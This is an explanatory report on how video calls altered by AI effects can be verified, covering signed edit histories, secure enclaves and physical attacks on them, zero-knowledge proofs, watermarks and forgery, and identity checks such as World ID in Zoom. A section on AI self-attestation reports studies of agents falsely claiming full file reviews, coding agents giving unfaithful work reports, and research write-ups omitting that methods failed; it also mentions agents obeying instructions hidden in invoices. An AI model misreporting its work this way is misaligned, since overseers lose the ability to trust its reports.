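A camera's signature stops matching the picture as soon as software improves it. Suppose Marta's camera signs the four-pixel picture from the earlier example, with brightness values 20, 9, 30 and 2 and a hash of 4. Noise removal changes the 9 to a 10. Background replacement then changes the last pixel, which shows part of her kitchen, from 2 to 12, and the hash becomes 13. Her colleague receives the new picture with a signature for the old hash, so the check fails.

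The calling app could sign the finished picture instead, but its signature would still be valid if the picture contained a face swap. The viewer needs evidence that the picture is the camera's frame with only harmless changes. In *VerITAS*, Datta, Chen and Boneh call this "glass-to-glass security", or security from the camera to the viewer's screen without having to trust the editing software.

### Signing again with an edit history

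Under C2PA, each program that changes a picture signs it again, names the source picture as an "ingredient" and lists its changes as "actions". In C2PA's guidance, an "opened" action points to the original as the parent. Docs.rs' *s2pa 0.1.0*, the documentation for a code library, lists a "filtered" action for changes to appearance and another for placing a second picture in the first. Marta's app could record that it opened the camera's frame, filtered it and placed an office behind her.

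Her colleague's software can check the app's signature on the new hash, 13, but it can't check that 20, 10, 30 and 12 came from 20, 9, 30 and 2, because it doesn't have the original. Sending the original would reveal the kitchen that Marta wanted to hide. C2PA's records may reveal it anyway. Zhang, Yang and colleagues point out in *Eva* that these records can include a thumbnail of the original footage.

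The history can therefore be trusted only if the software that signs it can be trusted. According to Zhang and colleagues, an attacker who extracts the signing key from an editing program can sign any picture with any history. Datta and colleagues write that open-source editing tools typically have no way to protect a key, which would be a problem for OBS. On a call, every program that alters the frame would have to sign it again, and a false entry from any one of them could make the whole record false.

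An edit history is the easiest of these remedies to add to a live stream because an ordinary laptop can hash and sign a compressed frame in well under a millisecond.

### Running the effects in protected hardware

A trusted execution environment gives stronger evidence because the processor, rather than the program itself, reports which program ran. When a program loads into the protected area, often called an enclave, the processor hashes its code. This hash is called the "measurement", and it changes if even one instruction changes. The program then creates a key pair inside the enclave, and a protected component of the processor signs a "quote", a statement containing the measurement and the program's public key.

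The viewer's software verifies the quote through a process called remote attestation. It follows a chain of certificates from the quote to the chip's maker and compares the measurement with a list of approved programs. It also checks that the quote is fresh, for example by looking for a random number that it sent when the call began. If these checks pass, it accepts frames signed with the enclave's key. One quote can cover the whole call, so each frame needs only an ordinary signature.

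In Marta's case, the program in the enclave would check the camera's signature on the original frame, remove the noise, replace the background and sign the result. Her colleague could then confirm, without seeing the kitchen, that approved code had made the picture from a signed camera frame. This supports origin and integrity through the processing. It also supports part of fidelity, because approved code wouldn't swap her face.

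*Vronicle* (2021) applied this idea to video. It ran video filters in Intel SGX enclaves on Microsoft's Azure cloud and gave viewers a record of the original recording and every later step. It is designed to protect against attackers who control the network and all software outside the enclaves. It was orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods, which needed minutes for one small frame, but its developers described it as suitable for offline use.

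Live AI effects usually run on a graphics or AI chip, so the enclave's protection has to extend to that chip. Intel no longer puts SGX in new processors for ordinary PCs, so a calling company would probably run the enclave on a server. Callers could then encrypt frames so that only the enclave could decrypt them, and the company could improve the picture without being able to watch the call.

The approved program also has to be hard to misuse. Background replacement, like a face swap, blends two pictures using a mask, which in this case marks the pixels that belong to the person. If the program accepted a mask from outside, an impostor could mark their own face as background and supply Marta's face as the replacement picture. The measurement would still match and the signature would still be valid. The program therefore has to compute the mask itself, and the measurement has to cover the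 neural network that computes it as well as the surrounding code.

In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on this hardware: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each uses a small device placed between a computer's memory and its motherboard. The first two work only with an older type of memory. TEE.fail works with the current type and defeats the latest protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia, according to a report quoted by the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2025) in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. The report called it cheap and simple, although the attacker must also take over the operating system. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security notice, covers recent generations of Xeon server processors. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying they could also break attestation for Nvidia's graphics chips, which a calling company might use to run its AI effects.

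Intel and AMD responded that their products are not meant to stop attacks that require physical access. Schneier objects that these enclaves are supposed to resist exactly that threat. His objection is strong for video calls, because a fraudulent caller owns the computer and can open its case at any time.

One compromised processor can also undermine trust in the others. Keysight (2025) explains that each SGX processor has its own attestation key, so a leak exposes only that processor's identity. But the viewer's software can't tell whether a quote came from a leaked key. An impostor who extracted one key could run a face swap on any computer and attach a quote that names the approved program.

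*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that the location of the hardware therefore matters as much as its design. An ordinary attestation quote identifies the program and the chip, but not the building or the people who can enter it. A calling company could keep the enclaves in its own data centres and have its app accept quotes only from those machines. The impostor would then need help from inside the company, but the viewer would have to trust the company as well as the chipmaker.

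### Proving edits without showing the original

A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs. In Datta and colleagues' system, the public inputs are the edited picture *x*, the editing function *f* and the camera's public key. The secret inputs are the original picture *w* and its signature *σ*. The proof shows that its maker has a *w* and a *σ* such that

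*f*(*w*) = *x*, and *σ* is a valid signature on *w*.

For Marta, *x* is the frame with the office and *w* is the frame with the kitchen. Her colleague would learn that a signed original exists and that the permitted edits turn it into the picture on the screen. Marta's computer can make the proof, and the viewer has to trust the camera but not the computer. A forger who swapped the face can't produce a valid proof, because they have no signed original that the permitted edits would turn into the forgery.

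Software has to express the edit as equations before it can prove it. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level IVC*, convert a pixel from colour to grey with

1000 × grey + remainder = 299 × red + 587 × green + 114 × blue.

If the red, green and blue values are 200, 100 and 50, the right side is 124,200, so the grey value is 124 and the remainder is 200. The proof must also show that the grey value lies between 0 and 255. Otherwise, a cheat could choose a value far outside that range and balance it with a huge remainder. A 720p frame has 921,600 pixels, and each needs equations like this.

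Proving the signature often takes more computation than proving the edit. To show that the camera signed the original, the proof has to recompute the hash of the whole picture. Datta and colleagues found that their machine couldn't do this even for a one-megapixel photograph with Poseidon, a hash designed for such proofs. They switched to a hash that uses only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers, and proved edits to a 30-megapixel photograph in under an hour, for about $2.42 in rented computing. If the signer is a powerful server that does more work in advance, the proof takes under five minutes and costs about $0.09. Either way, a reader's browser can check the proof in about two seconds.

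Researchers have since reduced the memory that these proofs need. *VIMz* (Dziembowski, Ebrahimi and Hassanizadeh, 2025) reports that *ZK-IMG* (2022), which could prove edits to high-definition pictures, needed about 305 gigabytes of memory to prove a sharpening filter, while the *VIMz* system needed 2.8. The *VIMz* system proves the edit a few rows at a time and uses a technique called folding, which merges two sets of equations into one of the same size, so the number of equations doesn't grow as the proof advances.

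*HyperVerITAS* (Greiner, Mowery and Soni, 2026) produced a proof for a crop of a 33-megapixel photograph in 6.6 minutes on a laptop, using 27 gigabytes. The paper also identifies a privacy flaw in the original VerITAS, whose proof of a conversion to grey publishes the rounding error for each pixel. A malicious viewer could use these errors to reconstruct the original picture with high fidelity.

### Proof times and the 33-millisecond frame

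These systems are practical for a newspaper publishing a photograph, but far too slow for a video call, which allows 33 milliseconds per frame. Dziembowski and colleagues needed 187 seconds on a mid-range laptop to generate a proof for cropping one 720p picture, and 555 seconds for blurring one.

Video also has to be compressed, which changes the picture. An encoder predicts each small block of the picture from others it has already processed, then stores a rounded version of the difference. The viewer's decoder can recover both the prediction and the rounded difference from the compressed file, so Zhang and colleagues' proof doesn't have to repeat the search that led to the prediction. It only has to show that the edited block minus the prediction rounds to the stored difference.

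With this method, Zhang and colleagues generated a proof for a one-minute 720p video in about 2.5 hours, or about 5 seconds a frame, on a desktop with an RTX 3080 graphics card. The final proof is 448 bytes long. The test video had no edits, so the proof covered only the signature and the compression. The viewer's computer took about 114 seconds to verify the video, mostly to hash the data recovered by the decoder. Even with instant proof generation, a viewer using this version would fall further behind with every minute of a live call.

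The table compares the time needed to prove one frame against a 33-millisecond budget. The hardware differs between rows, so the times are useful as orders of magnitude but not for ranking the rows.

| What the proof covers | System | Time per frame | Multiple of the frame budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression only, 720p | Zhang and colleagues, desktop with graphics card | 5.1 s | About 150 |
| Conversion to grey, 720p | Bai and colleagues, 8-core processor | 115 s | About 3,400 |
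| Crop, 720p | Dziembowski and colleagues, laptop | 187 s | About 5,600 |
| Blur, 720p | Dziembowski and colleagues, laptop | 555 s | About 16,700 |
| Small neural network, 720p | Bai and colleagues, 8-core processor | 336 s | About 10,100 |
| 12-layer vision transformer, 480p | Bai and colleagues, 8-core processor | 0.97 hours | About 105,000 |

The last two rows matter most for AI effects. The equation for combining Marta with an office background is simple, but a neural network chooses the mask, so the proof has to cover the network too. Otherwise an impostor could choose the mask freely, as with a badly designed enclave program. Proving a neural network takes a lot of computation because it relies on steps other than addition and multiplication. One common step, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero, and the proof has to break each number into bits to show its sign.

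Bai and colleagues reduced the computation needed for proofs in ways that weaken or change what they prove. For the small network, the proof checks only 90 pseudo-randomly chosen positions in each block of the picture. A cheat who altered 15% of the positions in one block would have a 0.85⁹⁰ chance of escaping detection, or about one in two million, but one who altered 1% would escape about 40% of the time. For the vision transformer, a larger type of network, they replaced several functions with simpler approximations, so a calling app would have to run the simplified network for the proof to match its picture. Both networks analyse video rather than redraw it. Proving the transformer's processing of one second of 480p video would take about 29 hours.

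Proofs have become much faster, though. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a 2016 system would need up to 18,676 microseconds per pixel, about 3,400 times the 5.5 microseconds theirs needs. Proving compression alone in real time would require a further 150-fold speedup, which graphics cards and better algorithms might provide. *zk-Cinema* (Frolov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest system, which represents common video edits as matrix multiplications because these are easier to prove. Frolov and colleagues describe its performance as competitive with earlier work, so it is still far from live use, and proofs of neural effects are much further away.

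### Signing what the picture means

A noise filter changes a frame's hash but leaves the face recognisable, so a camera could sign a description of the picture instead of its pixels. Researchers have tried this with photographs, using descriptions that record whose face appears and whether the scene is indoors. The viewer's software extracts the same kind of description from the picture it receives and accepts the signature if the two descriptions are close enough. Neither the original nor a long proof has to be sent with the video.

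The forgeries a viewer can catch depend on which description of the frame the camera signs. If it signs the positions of facial landmarks, Marta's frame would pass, because noise removal and background replacement would barely move the landmarks. But a live face swap might also pass, because it copies the impostor's expression and head angle. A face-recognition embedding would catch the swap but miss lip matching, which landmarks would catch, so the camera would need to sign both.

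The microphone or camera could also sign a transcript of the speech. The transcript would still match the speech after noise suppression, compression or the use of an avatar, because none of these should change the words. Translation does change them, but the signed Spanish could still be used to check the translation. If Marta said €19,000 and the English voice said €90,000, the transcript would show €19,000, provided that the device's speech recogniser transcribed her correctly.

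The processing is light enough to run during a live call. Calling apps already track facial landmarks in real time for makeup and avatars, and because a person's identity doesn't change from frame to frame, the camera could sign an identity embedding just once a second. The viewer has to trust the camera's recognition software as well as its signing key.

The tolerance that lets honest effects through also lets a forger keep adjusting a false picture until its measurements fall within the limit. Researchers have shown that small deliberate changes can fool face-recognition networks. The signature protects only what the description covers, so a signed face and transcript don't help Marta's colleague check the invoice she holds up to the camera. An embedding is also biometric data. If Marta uses an avatar because she doesn't want to be seen, sending a signed embedding of her real face would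 defeat the purpose and give a dishonest viewer the input that a one-photo face swap needs.

### Coding the light in the room

Noise-coded illumination makes a room's lamps flicker faintly in a code, putting the evidence of a video's authenticity in the light instead of the file. A Cornell University team led by Peter Michael presented it at a graphics conference in August 2025, according to PetaPixel's *Flickering Lights Encoded Into Videos Could Help Fight Against Fake Footage* (2025).

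In a simplified version, the code for four frames is +1, −1, −1, +1, and the lamp changes a pixel's brightness by 2 around an average of 100. The camera records 102, 98, 98 and 102. Anyone with the code multiplies each value by its code number and averages the results:

(102 − 98 − 98 + 102) ÷ 4 = 2.

The result is the lamp's contribution to that pixel. For a forged pixel with a constant brightness of 100, it is (100 − 100 − 100 + 100) ÷ 4 = 0. Doing this for every pixel produces a rough second video of the scene as lit by the coded lamp. TechRadar's *These scientists have a unique way of tackling video deepfakes* describes this video as low-fidelity and time-stamped, and reports that the method works with different levels of compression and with a moving camera. Slashdot's *Cornell Researchers Develop Invisible Light-Based Watermark To Detect Deepfakes* reports that inserted objects often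 appear as solid black areas and removed footage as gaps. The team used up to three codes in one scene, and with three codes a forger would have to produce three matching hidden videos.

Marta's effects would interfere with this method. The office behind her never received the coded light, so it would appear black, as a forged object would. A noise filter that averages neighbouring frames might also remove the flicker, since the code is designed to resemble noise. The person checking has to wait for enough frames to separate the code from real noise, and has to trust whoever controls the lamps and keeps the code secret.

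### Live calls and later disputes

The remedies differ most in how quickly the evidence arrives and whom the viewer has to trust.

| Remedy | What goes in | What reaches the viewer | Delay | Whom or what the viewer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit history | Signed frame and the edited version | Edited frame and a signed list of changes | Under a millisecond a frame to sign | The camera and every program that edits |
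| Protected hardware | Signed frame and an approved program | Edited frame, signature and one quote per call | Little beyond the effects themselves | The camera, the chipmaker and whoever can open the machine |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Signed frame, permitted edits and heavy computation | Edited frame and a proof | Seconds to about an hour a frame | The camera |
| Signed meaning | Signed landmarks, embedding or transcript | Edited frame and the signed description | Probably short enough for a call | The camera and the recognition software |
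| Coded lighting | A room lit by coded lamps | Ordinary video, which the code holder can check | A stretch of video | Whoever controls the lamps and the code |

A calling company could combine protected hardware with proofs. An enclave would sign each frame during the call, when the colleague has to decide about the invoice. If someone later disputed what happened, Marta could produce a proof that doesn't depend on the enclave. She would have to keep the uncompressed frames that the camera signed, because the proof needs the original data. An hour of 720p video takes up about 150 gigabytes in the usual reduced-colour format, which uses 1.5 bytes per pixel. At Zhang and colleagues' speed, proving that hour would take more than six days, even without AI effects.

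Proving only the disputed part would be more manageable. If the camera signed every ten seconds separately, a proof for one 300-frame stretch would take about 27 minutes, for compression alone. The published timings cover only pictures, but a dispute over whether someone said €19,000 or €90,000 would depend on the sound. Sound involves much less data, so a separate proof should take less computation, but noise suppression in calls also uses neural networks, and the proof would have to cover those too.

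## Whether an AI system can vouch for its own output

Signatures, protected hardware and proofs all use outside evidence to establish what software did to a picture. It would be simpler if an AI system could vouch for itself. People use the word "attestation" for three ways it might do so. A language model can generate a statement about its own work. The software around a model can attach a signed label or an invisible watermark. A processor can use remote attestation to prove which program it ran.

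Suppose Marta's translated voice approves €90,000. Her colleague could ask the translation system whether it changed the figure, look for a watermark in the audio, or check an attestation quote, which is a signed record of the software running on the translation company's server. Each check would support a different conclusion, and different people could make each conclusion false.

| Attestation | What it can establish | Who or what could make it false |
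|---|---|---|
| A model's statement | That the model generated those words | The operator, through the model's instructions, or the model by mistake |
| A signed label or watermark | That a particular company's software probably handled the video | A company that mislabels its output, or a forger who copies a mark or steals a key |
| Hardware attestation | Which program ran | Someone who has extracted a chip's key |

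Even a valid hardware quote authenticates only the program, not its input. It could show that an avatar company's approved software drew a frame, but the same software would work just as well with a photograph of someone else.

### Models' accounts of their own work

A noise filter or a face-swapping network can't describe its own output, because it produces only sound or pixels. Systems that include a language model, such as interactive avatars and the AI agents that now attend meetings, can answer questions about themselves. But the operator writes the system's instructions, so a fraudster can have an avatar claim to be human. Language models' statements about themselves are unreliable even without such an instruction.

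Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, had twelve models review collections of files and report the scope of their review. Each collection was small enough for the model to process at once, and a file counted as covered if the agent had seen at least one line unique to it. Even so, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs the final report falsely claimed a full review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the missed files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects planted in the files about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file.

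The figure is lower but still high in real work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports that agents had given software developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong when developers challenged them, 69% overstated success. In one case, an agent reported that its change would create some missing database tables, but the routine it added discarded every command it was supposed to run.

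A report can also mislead without containing a false sentence. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two leading models a large computing budget to invent a training method. Both models reran nearly identical experiments, so that random variation would make a useless method look better. One model's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and the other's omitted them. Both write-ups described the methods in detail but left out that they were unhelpful, already known or both. A translation system could similarly mislead Marta's colleague by correctly reporting that it had translated every sentence but omitting that it had guessed at a muffled number.

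The researchers caught these errors because separate software had recorded what the agents did. The Peking University and Microsoft team that studied developers' sessions also built a detector that compares each report with that record. The detector scored 93% on a measure that counts both missed and wrongly flagged reports, about 13 points higher than the same model scored when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. On a video call, the equivalent record would be the calling app's log of which effects ran, and anyone who could trust that log would have little need for the model's own account.

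### Whether a model recognises its own work

A model might instead examine a clip afterwards and recognise it as its own, but the evidence on text is discouraging. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten language models to identify which of the ten had written each text. They were right about 10% of the time, the same as guessing. For the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. When asked only whether they had written a text themselves, the models were right 82% of the time on short texts and 72% on long ones, but always answering "no" would have scored 90%.

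In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found that models register their own writing in a way that these answers may not reflect. A language model predicts each next word, and entropy measures how widely it spreads probability across the possible words. Each of five large models had lower entropy when reading its own text than when reading text from the other four. The models could also report when someone had inserted words into their replies. The effect was nearly absent in the smallest models. But measuring entropy requires access to the model, which the viewer of a call doesn't have, and the experiments covered only text.

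A company's chatbot may fail to recognize video made by the company's own generator. *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) reports a test by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources. NewsGuard made 20 false videos with OpenAI's generator Sora, removed the visible logo with a free tool and asked three chatbots two questions about each video. OpenAI's ChatGPT failed to identify the video as AI-generated in 37 of 40 attempts, xAI's Grok in 38 and Google's Gemini in 31. ChatGPT disclosed in only 2.5% of the tests that it could not detect AI content, although an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to NewsGuard that it cannot.

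Gemini did much better with images from Google's own generator, identifying all five that NewsGuard tested after removing the visible mark. Google attributes this to SynthID, its invisible watermark. Gemini was therefore relying on a label other software had added, and didn't need to recognise anything in the picture itself.

### How a watermark gets into video and out again

An invisible watermark is a faint pattern that one program adds to a picture and a matching program can detect. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes an encoder that adds the mark after a model generates an image, so the same encoder can work with different generators. Other systems add the mark during generation.

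Video Seal, an open system for watermarking video, hides a 256-bit message in the frames. A neural network takes a frame and the message and outputs small changes to the pixels, which the software multiplies by a strength setting and adds to the frame. A higher setting makes the watermark easier to recover but also easier to see. The developers trained this network together with a second one that reads the message, and compressed the video in between so that the two learned patterns that could survive compression.

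The reading network gives each bit a score in every frame, positive for 1 and negative for 0, and the software averages the scores over the clip. If a bit scores 0.4, −0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 in four frames, the average is 0.2 and the bit reads as 1, even though the second frame alone would give 0.

A watermark reader extracts 256 bits even from unmarked video, so it needs a way to rule out coincidence. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) treats each bit of unmarked content as a coin toss, so about 128 of the 256 bits should match the expected message by luck. Requiring at least 167 matches keeps the chance of a false match below one in a million. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that such guarantees are possible because someone deliberately put the pattern there. A detector that searches for a generator's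 accidental traces can't offer them.

The guarantee is weaker when the expected message isn't known in advance. Checking a clip for one avatar company's mark means comparing it with a single message, but identifying which of 100,000 registered avatars it shows takes 100,000 comparisons, and the chance of a false match can then reach one in ten. Kazempourradi and colleagues also tested TrustMark, an image watermark whose detector can run without an expected message. Depending on the version, it reported a mark in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images.

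Speed is not a serious obstacle on a call. In the same tests, PixelSeal, a related system, took about 9 milliseconds per million pixels on a data-centre graphics card. That is roughly 8 milliseconds for a 720p frame, or about a quarter of the time available for each frame.

### What survives compression and re-recording

A watermark on a call has to survive the repeated compression that also erases much of the evidence detectors need. *VideoMarkBench* (2025) found that watermarks withstood dropped or swapped frames but were more vulnerable to compression. *Pixel Seal* (2025) found that every method it compared recovered fewer bits after video compression than after image compression. The table gives some measured results. CRF is a compression setting, and higher values discard more detail.

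| What happened to the picture | Watermark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 video compression settings | *COVER* (2026) | 94% of bits correct on average, 74% at worst |
| The strongest setting of each of four compression types | VideoShield, tested in *COVER* | 79% of bits correct on average |
| H.264 compression at CRF 23 and 28 | *Asymmetric Phase Coding Video Watermarking* (2026) | Message fully recovered from all three clips |
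| H.264 compression at CRF 32 | *Asymmetric Phase Coding Video Watermarking* | Message fully recovered from one clip of three |
| Still images cropped to half their width and height | Video Seal, tested by Kazempourradi and colleagues | 50% of bits correct, the same as guessing |
| Still images photographed from a screen at 30 cm | Four systems compared in *NiMark* (2026) | 88% to 99% of bits correct |

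At the worst rate in the first row, about 189 bits of a 256-bit message would match, well above the threshold of 167. In the same tests, Video Seal's match rate fell towards 50% wherever compression was strong, and at that level the message can't be read. These are averages, so some clips will do worse.

Matching an expected watermark message is much easier than reading an unknown one. At a low strength setting, PixelSeal preserved 98.8% of its bits after ordinary JPEG compression of still images, and every image passed the threshold test for a match. But all 256 bits were correct in only 31.8% of the images, so a tool that needs the exact identifier, for example to look up a stored record, would fail on most of them unless the message included error correction.

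The cropping result is a problem for video calls because automatic framing crops the picture by default in several products. *Asymmetric Phase Coding Video Watermarking* describes a variant that can locate the crop and recover the message after the frame has lost a tenth of its width and height, but it is somewhat less resistant to changes in timing. The viewer's computer can also affect the result. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that some bits came out differently on two common types of processor because the software converted colours slightly differently on each.

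Evidence about re-recording comes mostly from still images. For video, *SPDMark* (2025) only simulated a screen recording, by shrinking the picture to 70%, enlarging it again, adding noise, darkening the corners and compressing the result. The simulation did not include the angled view or the reflections that a phone captures when filming a monitor.

### Forged marks

Anyone who can put a valid mark on unmarked video can make a genuine recording look AI-generated, or make a fake look authentic. For example, a forger could add an avatar company's mark to a genuine recording of Marta approving €90,000, so that she could dismiss it as AI-generated. A forger could also copy the mark that links a broadcaster's footage to its signed record and put it on a fake.

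Ordinary editing is unlikely to create a valid mark by accident, and *VideoMarkBench* found that such edits remove marks much more easily than they forge them. Deliberate attacks are more worrying. The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) describes attacks that transfer the signal from a marked image to a clean one, and one of them needs only a single marked image. These attacks target images, but a video gives an attacker hundreds of images to work from.

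A digital signature inside the watermark stops a forger from composing a new message. It doesn't stop the forger from copying a signed message to another video, unless the message also describes the video it belongs to. C2PA acknowledges in its guidance that watermarks can "be removed or spoofed" and recommends combining them with signed records and fingerprints.

### What a missing label shows

AI systems add labels and watermarks only if their makers choose to. A fraudster can swap faces with a free program that adds no mark, or remove the mark that a commercial service added. A missing label therefore does not show that the video is genuine.

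There is still a reasonable case for default labelling. Most people who make synthetic video use a few large services and never change the settings, so automatic marks from those services would cover a large share of it. C2PA advises organisations buying AI tools to ask whether the tool attaches credentials without users having to enable a setting. The EU's marking duty also pushes providers towards labelling by default. Casual fakes would become easier to catch, and a determined forger would at least have to find another tool or learn to remove the mark.

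Suppose 10,000 calls include 950 honest avatars and 50 face swaps by fraudsters, and default marks reach the viewer on 90% of the avatars and 10% of the swaps. Then 860 calls carry a mark and 9,140 do not. Only 140 of the unmarked calls, or 1.5%, show a generated face, compared with 10% of all calls, so a missing mark is quite good evidence that the face came from a camera. But 45 of the unmarked calls, or 0.49%, are frauds, compared with 0.50% of all calls, so a missing mark is almost no help to a clerk deciding whether to pay.

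The clerk learns equally little about fraud from the presence of a mark, since only 5 of the 860 marked calls are fraudulent. A mark is still a reason to find out who controls the avatar.

### AI agents in the participant list

Software also joins meetings under its own name, most commonly as an assistant that transcribes and summarises the conversation. Often one participant has added it without telling the others. In March 2026, Microsoft announced that Teams would detect such external bots as they try to join, label them in the lobby and let the meeting's organiser decide whether to admit them. The feature is on by default, and Microsoft planned to finish releasing it worldwide by the end of October.

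Teams detects bots from technical data that a participant's software sends when it joins, so the label doesn't depend on how the participant looks or sounds. Microsoft warns that some bots will go undetected and asks users to report them. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Teams Meetings to Block Third-Party Recording Bots*, a commentary for administrators, supports the feature on balance because outside bots take confidential conversations out of a company's control, though it notes that cynics will see an attempt to protect sales of Microsoft's own meeting assistant.

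The method suits bots that connect openly as software. An interactive avatar could instead join through the ordinary Teams app using a virtual camera, and its connection would presumably look much like a person's. A missing bot label is therefore as weak a sign that a participant is human as a missing watermark is. The label also doesn't identify the person or company the bot acts for, which matters more once agents start to negotiate or make requests.

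### Credentials that tie an agent to a person

Some companies now offer to supply that link. World, an identity project that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded, announced a package for banks on 19 October 2026. According to FinWave Japan's *World、金融機関向けAIセキュリティ「World ID for banking and finance」を発表* (2026), the package combines the World ID app, a tool for Zoom meetings and AgentKit, a product for AI agents. According to Singal's *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (2026), it combines liveness checks, cryptographic credentials and verification of agents.

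World issues a person an ID after a device called the Orb photographs their face and irises to confirm that they are a unique human (Torpey, 2026, *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*). Torpey also reports that some of the first financial firms to try the Zoom tool, or their cryptocurrency arms, had bought World's digital token, so their early adoption is weak evidence of how well the system works.

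A delegated credential can use the same kind of signatures that protect a live stream. Suppose Marta wants an agent to settle routine invoices. She signs a statement containing the agent's public key, a limit of €20,000 and an expiry date. The agent signs each request with its own key. The supplier's software verifies both signatures and checks that the request comes from the agent Marta authorised, is within the limit and was made before the expiry date. It rejects a request for €90,000 or one from an agent that Marta never authorised.

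If the checks pass, the supplier knows that whoever holds Marta's key gave this agent permission to act within certain limits. The supplier still needs separate evidence that the key is hers. Proof that its holder is a unique human would not be enough, because a fraudster is also a unique human and can authorise an agent. Such proof is more useful for limiting how many agents one person runs, or for blocking all of a dishonest owner's agents at once, provided each person can obtain only one ID.

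Delegation also doesn't show that Marta approved a particular payment. She may have signed the permission weeks earlier, and the agent may have misread the invoice or followed an instruction that a fraudster hid in it. A thief who copies the agent's key could make requests up to the limit until the permission expires. Gervais (2026), in *What proof of human presence must mean*, argues that a biometric check must not only establish that a person is there but also link that person's deliberate approval to a specific action. Marta would have to see the amount and the account number on her own device and approve exactly those details.

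An agent's message that "Marta has approved this" is no substitute for her own approval, because it is a model's statement about its own work. The problem grows when one agent hands tasks to others. According to Anthropic's documentation for its Opus 5 model, quoted by Smyth and colleagues, the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". In their experiments, agents required to delegate covered more of the files, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete still came with misleading reports. A supplier dealing with a chain of agents would therefore need a signed permission for every link, and Marta's own approval of the payment at the end.

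## Verifying the person and the request

A clerk who receives a payment request on a call can check the caller and the request without judging whether the video is authentic. A login or a call to a number in the company directory works equally well whether the caller uses a blurred background, an avatar or no effects, and a perfect face swap doesn't help an impostor pass either check. World ID Deep Face, which the identity project World supplies for Zoom meetings, does use the video picture, but only as one of three images that must match.

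### The three-way match in Zoom

Torpey and Zoom (2026) describe the same sequence:

1. The user enrols at an Orb, World's face and iris scanner. A signed copy of the face image stays on the user's phone.
2. When a check is due, the user takes a selfie in World's phone app.
3. Zoom's Realtime Media Streams, a service that passes live meeting video to other programs, supplies a frame of the user's video.
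4. Software on the user's device compares the Orb image, the selfie and the frame.
5. If all three match, a "Human" badge appears on the user's video tile. Everyone on the call can see it, including people who don't use World.

A host can require the check in a waiting room before anyone joins, and participants can ask someone to repeat it during the call. The Orb image and the selfie together show that the enrolled person is holding the phone, and the frame links that person to the face in the meeting. If the comparison software makes no mistakes, the design should produce these results:

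| Situation | Orb image | Selfie | Meeting frame | Badge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta calls normally | Marta | Marta | Marta | Yes |
| An impostor has a World ID and wears Marta's face in the meeting | Impostor | Impostor | Marta | No |
| An impostor has Marta's unlocked phone and wears her face in the meeting | Marta | Impostor | Marta | No, unless a fake also fools the selfie check |
| An impostor has a World ID and shows their own face under Marta's name | Impostor | Impostor | Impostor | Yes |
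| Marta appears as an avatar made from her photograph | Marta | Marta | Avatar | Possibly |
| Someone off camera is threatening Marta | Marta | Marta | Marta | Yes |

The badge is strong evidence of presence at the moment of the check but weaker evidence of identity, because it doesn't include a name. The name on the tile comes from the Zoom account, so an impostor who enrols honestly at an Orb can call themselves Marta and still get a badge. A colleague would notice the wrong face, but a supplier who has never met Marta would not. An employer could fix this by recording which World ID belongs to which employee, though that would somewhat reduce the anonymity that World offers.

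Torpey reports that the badge also stays active on the Zoom account for 24 hours after a check by default, and employers can extend this to 30 days. If Marta passes at 9 a.m. on Monday and someone takes over her logged-in account at 5 p.m., the thief could have her badge for the next 16 hours. Marta could also pass the check with her own face and then switch to an avatar.

Retouching could cause honest callers to fail by making the frame less similar to the Orb image. In an invented example, the software requires a score of 0.60 for a match, and Marta's unedited frame scores 0.75. Skin smoothing might lower her score to 0.70, which still passes, while a filter that narrows her jaw and enlarges her eyes might lower it to 0.55, which fails. The vendor could reduce the threshold to 0.50, but then more strangers who resemble Marta would pass too. Neither company has given error rates in its announcements.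 The simplest remedy is for Marta to turn off her effects during the check.

Zoom announced the feature in April 2026 and invited organisations to test it. At the launch event, World showed a deepfake of Alex Blania, the chief executive of its parent company, and then the real Blania completing a selfie check from a hospital bed, according to Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV, AI agent management role with selfie biometrics*. The feature became generally available to Zoom's enterprise customers on 18 October. Bain Capital and the fund manager VanEck are among the first firms to adopt it in their workplaces, but World named no bank as a customer when it launched its wider package for financial firms.

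### Iris scans at work

Regulators have objected mainly to how World collects biometric data. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete the data it had gathered there, because it had obtained consent by handing out its digital token. The Philippine privacy commission reached a similar conclusion that October and told World to stop. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner had already called the collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". According to The Next Web's *Zoom partners with Sam Altman’s World* (2026), a Bavarian regulator issued an order in December 2024 for World to delete iris data, and Spain's regulator issued a formal warning in February 2026.

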